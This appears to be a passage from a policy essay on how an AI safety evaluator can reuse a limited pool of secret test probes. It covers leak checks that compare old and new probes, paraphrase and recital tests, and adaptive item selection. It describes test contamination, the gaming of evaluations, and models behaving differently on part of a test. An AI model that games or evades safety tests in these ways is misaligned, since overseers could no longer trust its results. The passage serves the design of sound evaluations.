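Ordinary development seems to do much less harm. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat their previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This suggests developers would lose little if evaluators withheld exact scores. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result at all costs, that result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Access to the data therefore seems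 more dangerous than access to the scores. None of the eight tasks was a safety test.

A strict pass mark can also exclude models that rarely fail. A model that fails only 0.2% of all probes will fail at least one of 300 about 45% of the time, and its developer won't know how close it came to passing. If the evaluator uses each probe only once, it can report the exact score, because the developer will not be tested on those probes again.

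### Comparing old and new probes

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) states that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and recommends keeping a held-out set and testing for leaks. An exam agency checks for leaked items by looking for drift in responses across thousands of test takers. An evaluator can check a single model for leaks by mixing old and new probes, unlabeled, in the same round.

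Suppose the model fails 2% of the old probes and 10% of the new ones. With n probes in each group, the standard error of the difference is √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90)/n). The 8-point gap equals three standard errors when n is about 154. With that many probes in each group, the evaluator has only an even chance of observing a gap of at least three standard errors. A 90% chance requires about 314 in each group. With 154 in each, the evaluator would see about three failures on the old probes and fifteen on the new ones. An exact calculation is better for counts this small, and by that method the probability of such a gap arising by luck is about 1 in 330.

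A round of 300 can therefore consist of 150 old probes and 150 new ones. Reusing the old ones reveals nothing new to the developer, who has already seen them. The 3,000 probes then last 19 rounds instead of ten, because every round after the first uses up only 150. Only the 150 new probes support a safety claim, so the bound weakens to 2%.

This check is much less sensitive for very safe models. If a model fails 1% of new probes and no old ones, the evaluator needs about 890 probes in each group for the difference to reach three standard errors. The new probes give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate whether or not the old ones have leaked.

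Comparing old and new probes is fair only if the two groups are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange when people write them at different times. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, not from years of reuse. The finding is reassuring about reusing test sets, but it also means that an 8-point gap between old and new probes could come entirely from how people wrote them.

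Splitting one large pool at random avoids this. The unused part of the 3,000 then differs from the used part only by chance, so comparing them is fair. When the unused part runs out, the evaluator can use older models as a reference, choosing open-weight ones that it runs itself and that have seen neither group of probes. If those models fail both groups at the same rate, a gap in the new model's results is more suspicious. But the reference models add their own error. With one that fails 10% of the probes in each group, the evaluator needs about 400 probes per group instead of 154.

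Rewording avoids much of the matching problem. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's scores on original items and on paraphrases of them. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the originals suggests memorization. Comparing more exposed models with less exposed ones would be misleading, because newer models are both more exposed and more capable. But a model would also pass this check if its developer had trained it on many paraphrases of each recorded probe.

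A model trained on test questions can sometimes recite them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four public base models (models without later training as assistants) on 20 benchmarks and found that some wrote out further test questions that were not in the prompt. One recited the next four programming problems in order, including the misspelling "examble". An evaluator that can run the base model should check whether it recites the probes. An exact recital is almost conclusive evidence that the model trained on them, though a model that recites nothing may still have done so.

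### Choosing probes adaptively

Since 2025, several research groups have applied item response theory to AI models, treating each model as a test taker. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions, then tested each new model by always choosing the most informative question next. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this method outperformed random selection with one-fiftieth as many questions.

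The method can also work for safety tests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ranked models using six of the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, which tests responses to risky requests. The ranking was close to the full benchmark's (a rank correlation of 0.91). In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks and 192 models. On three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones.

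Adaptive selection concentrates on the most informative probes, as it does with exam items. If a round needs 30 probes instead of 300 and each probe is used only once, a set of 3,000 could supply 100 rounds. But if only 300 of those probes are especially informative, they run out after ten rounds, and the evaluator then has to use ordinary ones. In the AIR-Bench study, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at about 50 prompts because the benchmark had so few highly informative ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

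Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, measured how much their adaptive tests overlap between models. Their program, ATLAS, gives every model the same first item, then picks each later item at random from the five most informative, an idea borrowed from exams. At its strictest setting, it needed 41 to 89 items on each of five main benchmarks. Across all settings, two models shared 11% to 24% of their items on average.

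Li and colleagues describe this as low overlap and broad use of the item bank. The overlap is low compared with a fixed test, where it is 100%. But on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 items, the 41-item tests had an overlap of 11%, compared with the 0.7% that even use would give. They also report an average exposure rate of 3.9% there. The average over the whole bank would have to be 0.7%, so the 3.9% presumably covers only items that were used at least once. In that case, ATLAS used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items. In two MMLU subjects with about 80 items each, the strictest setting gave every item to every model.

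Some of the apparent quality of the best items is also luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half, or 68% after a correction. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item values depend on which models were tested, so an evaluator would have to keep re-estimating them as models change.

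Six prompts may be enough to rank models but not to show that they are safe, since passing six random probes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Any stronger claim depends on the statistical model correctly predicting results on prompts the evaluator didn't send. Adaptive selection also avoids probes that nearly every model passes, although a new and dangerous failure might first appear on one of them.

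Adaptive selection therefore makes more sense for public probes used for frequent checks during development, and random selection for secret probes used in the final test. If an evaluator selects secret probes adaptively, it should cap their exposure and keep the complete log that *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) recommends, since each model receives a different sequence of probes.

Item response theory can also flag a model that fails easy items but passes hard ones, which requires no secret probes. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with extra caution on only part of a test, this check flagged 80% to 100% of those runs, depending on the instructions, and 10% of ordinary models. Combined with a comparison against the model's earlier results, it also caught most models that were extra cautious throughout. The researchers did not test the check on leaked items or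 on models trained to evade it.

### A policy for reusing probes

The evaluator with 3,000 probes could keep 2,400 for regular use, with a separate random order and exposure record for each developer. A developer's first round has 300 new probes, and each later round has 150 new and 150 old. At that rate, the 2,400 probes last each developer 15 rounds, or almost a year at the pace of the busiest companies on ARC Prize's page. The evaluator reports exact scores on the new probes. If it has a sealed environment, it can reuse a fixed set of 300 and report only pass or fail.

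The other 600 form a reserve that no developer sees in normal rounds. Half are a random sample of the ordinary probes, used to check a suspected leak. The other half are types of probe that the evaluator has never used, and they test whether a developer has trained on the familiar types. If results on old and new probes differ by three standard errors, the evaluator repeats the comparison with reserve probes before accusing anyone, because with five developers and 15 rounds each, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about 20% of the time.

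The evaluator retires a probe from a developer's safety score as soon as that developer has seen it, and then uses it only as an old probe in comparisons. The evaluator retires it for everyone if an exact copy becomes public, or if other developers' models start to do better on it than on unseen probes. The evaluator can then publish it so that outsiders can look for mistakes. This answers part of the objection in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that private test sets are hard to audit. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns that changing the items makes results hard to compare over time unless the evaluator keeps its writing rules, difficulty checks and a set of anchor items.

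The support for these rules varies:

| Rule | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate record for each developer | Developers can copy what they receive through an API | How often they keep or share probes is unknown |
| Draw secret probes at random | Adaptive tests of AI models overlap far more than evenly drawn ones | Secret safety probes would behave like public benchmark items |
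| Reply with pass or fail when reusing hidden probes | Proofs, and experiments on ordinary machine-learning tasks | Developers could still make enough progress on safety |
| Compare old and new probes | The method works on exams and has exposed leaked programming problems | It would work on safety probes, whose failures are rarer |
| Hold back whole types | Some AI models do worse on unfamiliar puzzle formats | Developers would train on familiar types of safety probe |
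| Publish retired probes | Outsiders can check published exam questions for errors | Publication wouldn't help developers train on the type |

The sizes of the rounds and the reserve are judgement calls, and an evaluator with more dangerous models to test might prefer fewer, larger rounds. To keep the policy going, the evaluator would have to write about 2,300 new probes a year. If it can write only 1,000, it can run about seven rounds a year for each developer and should save them for major releases.
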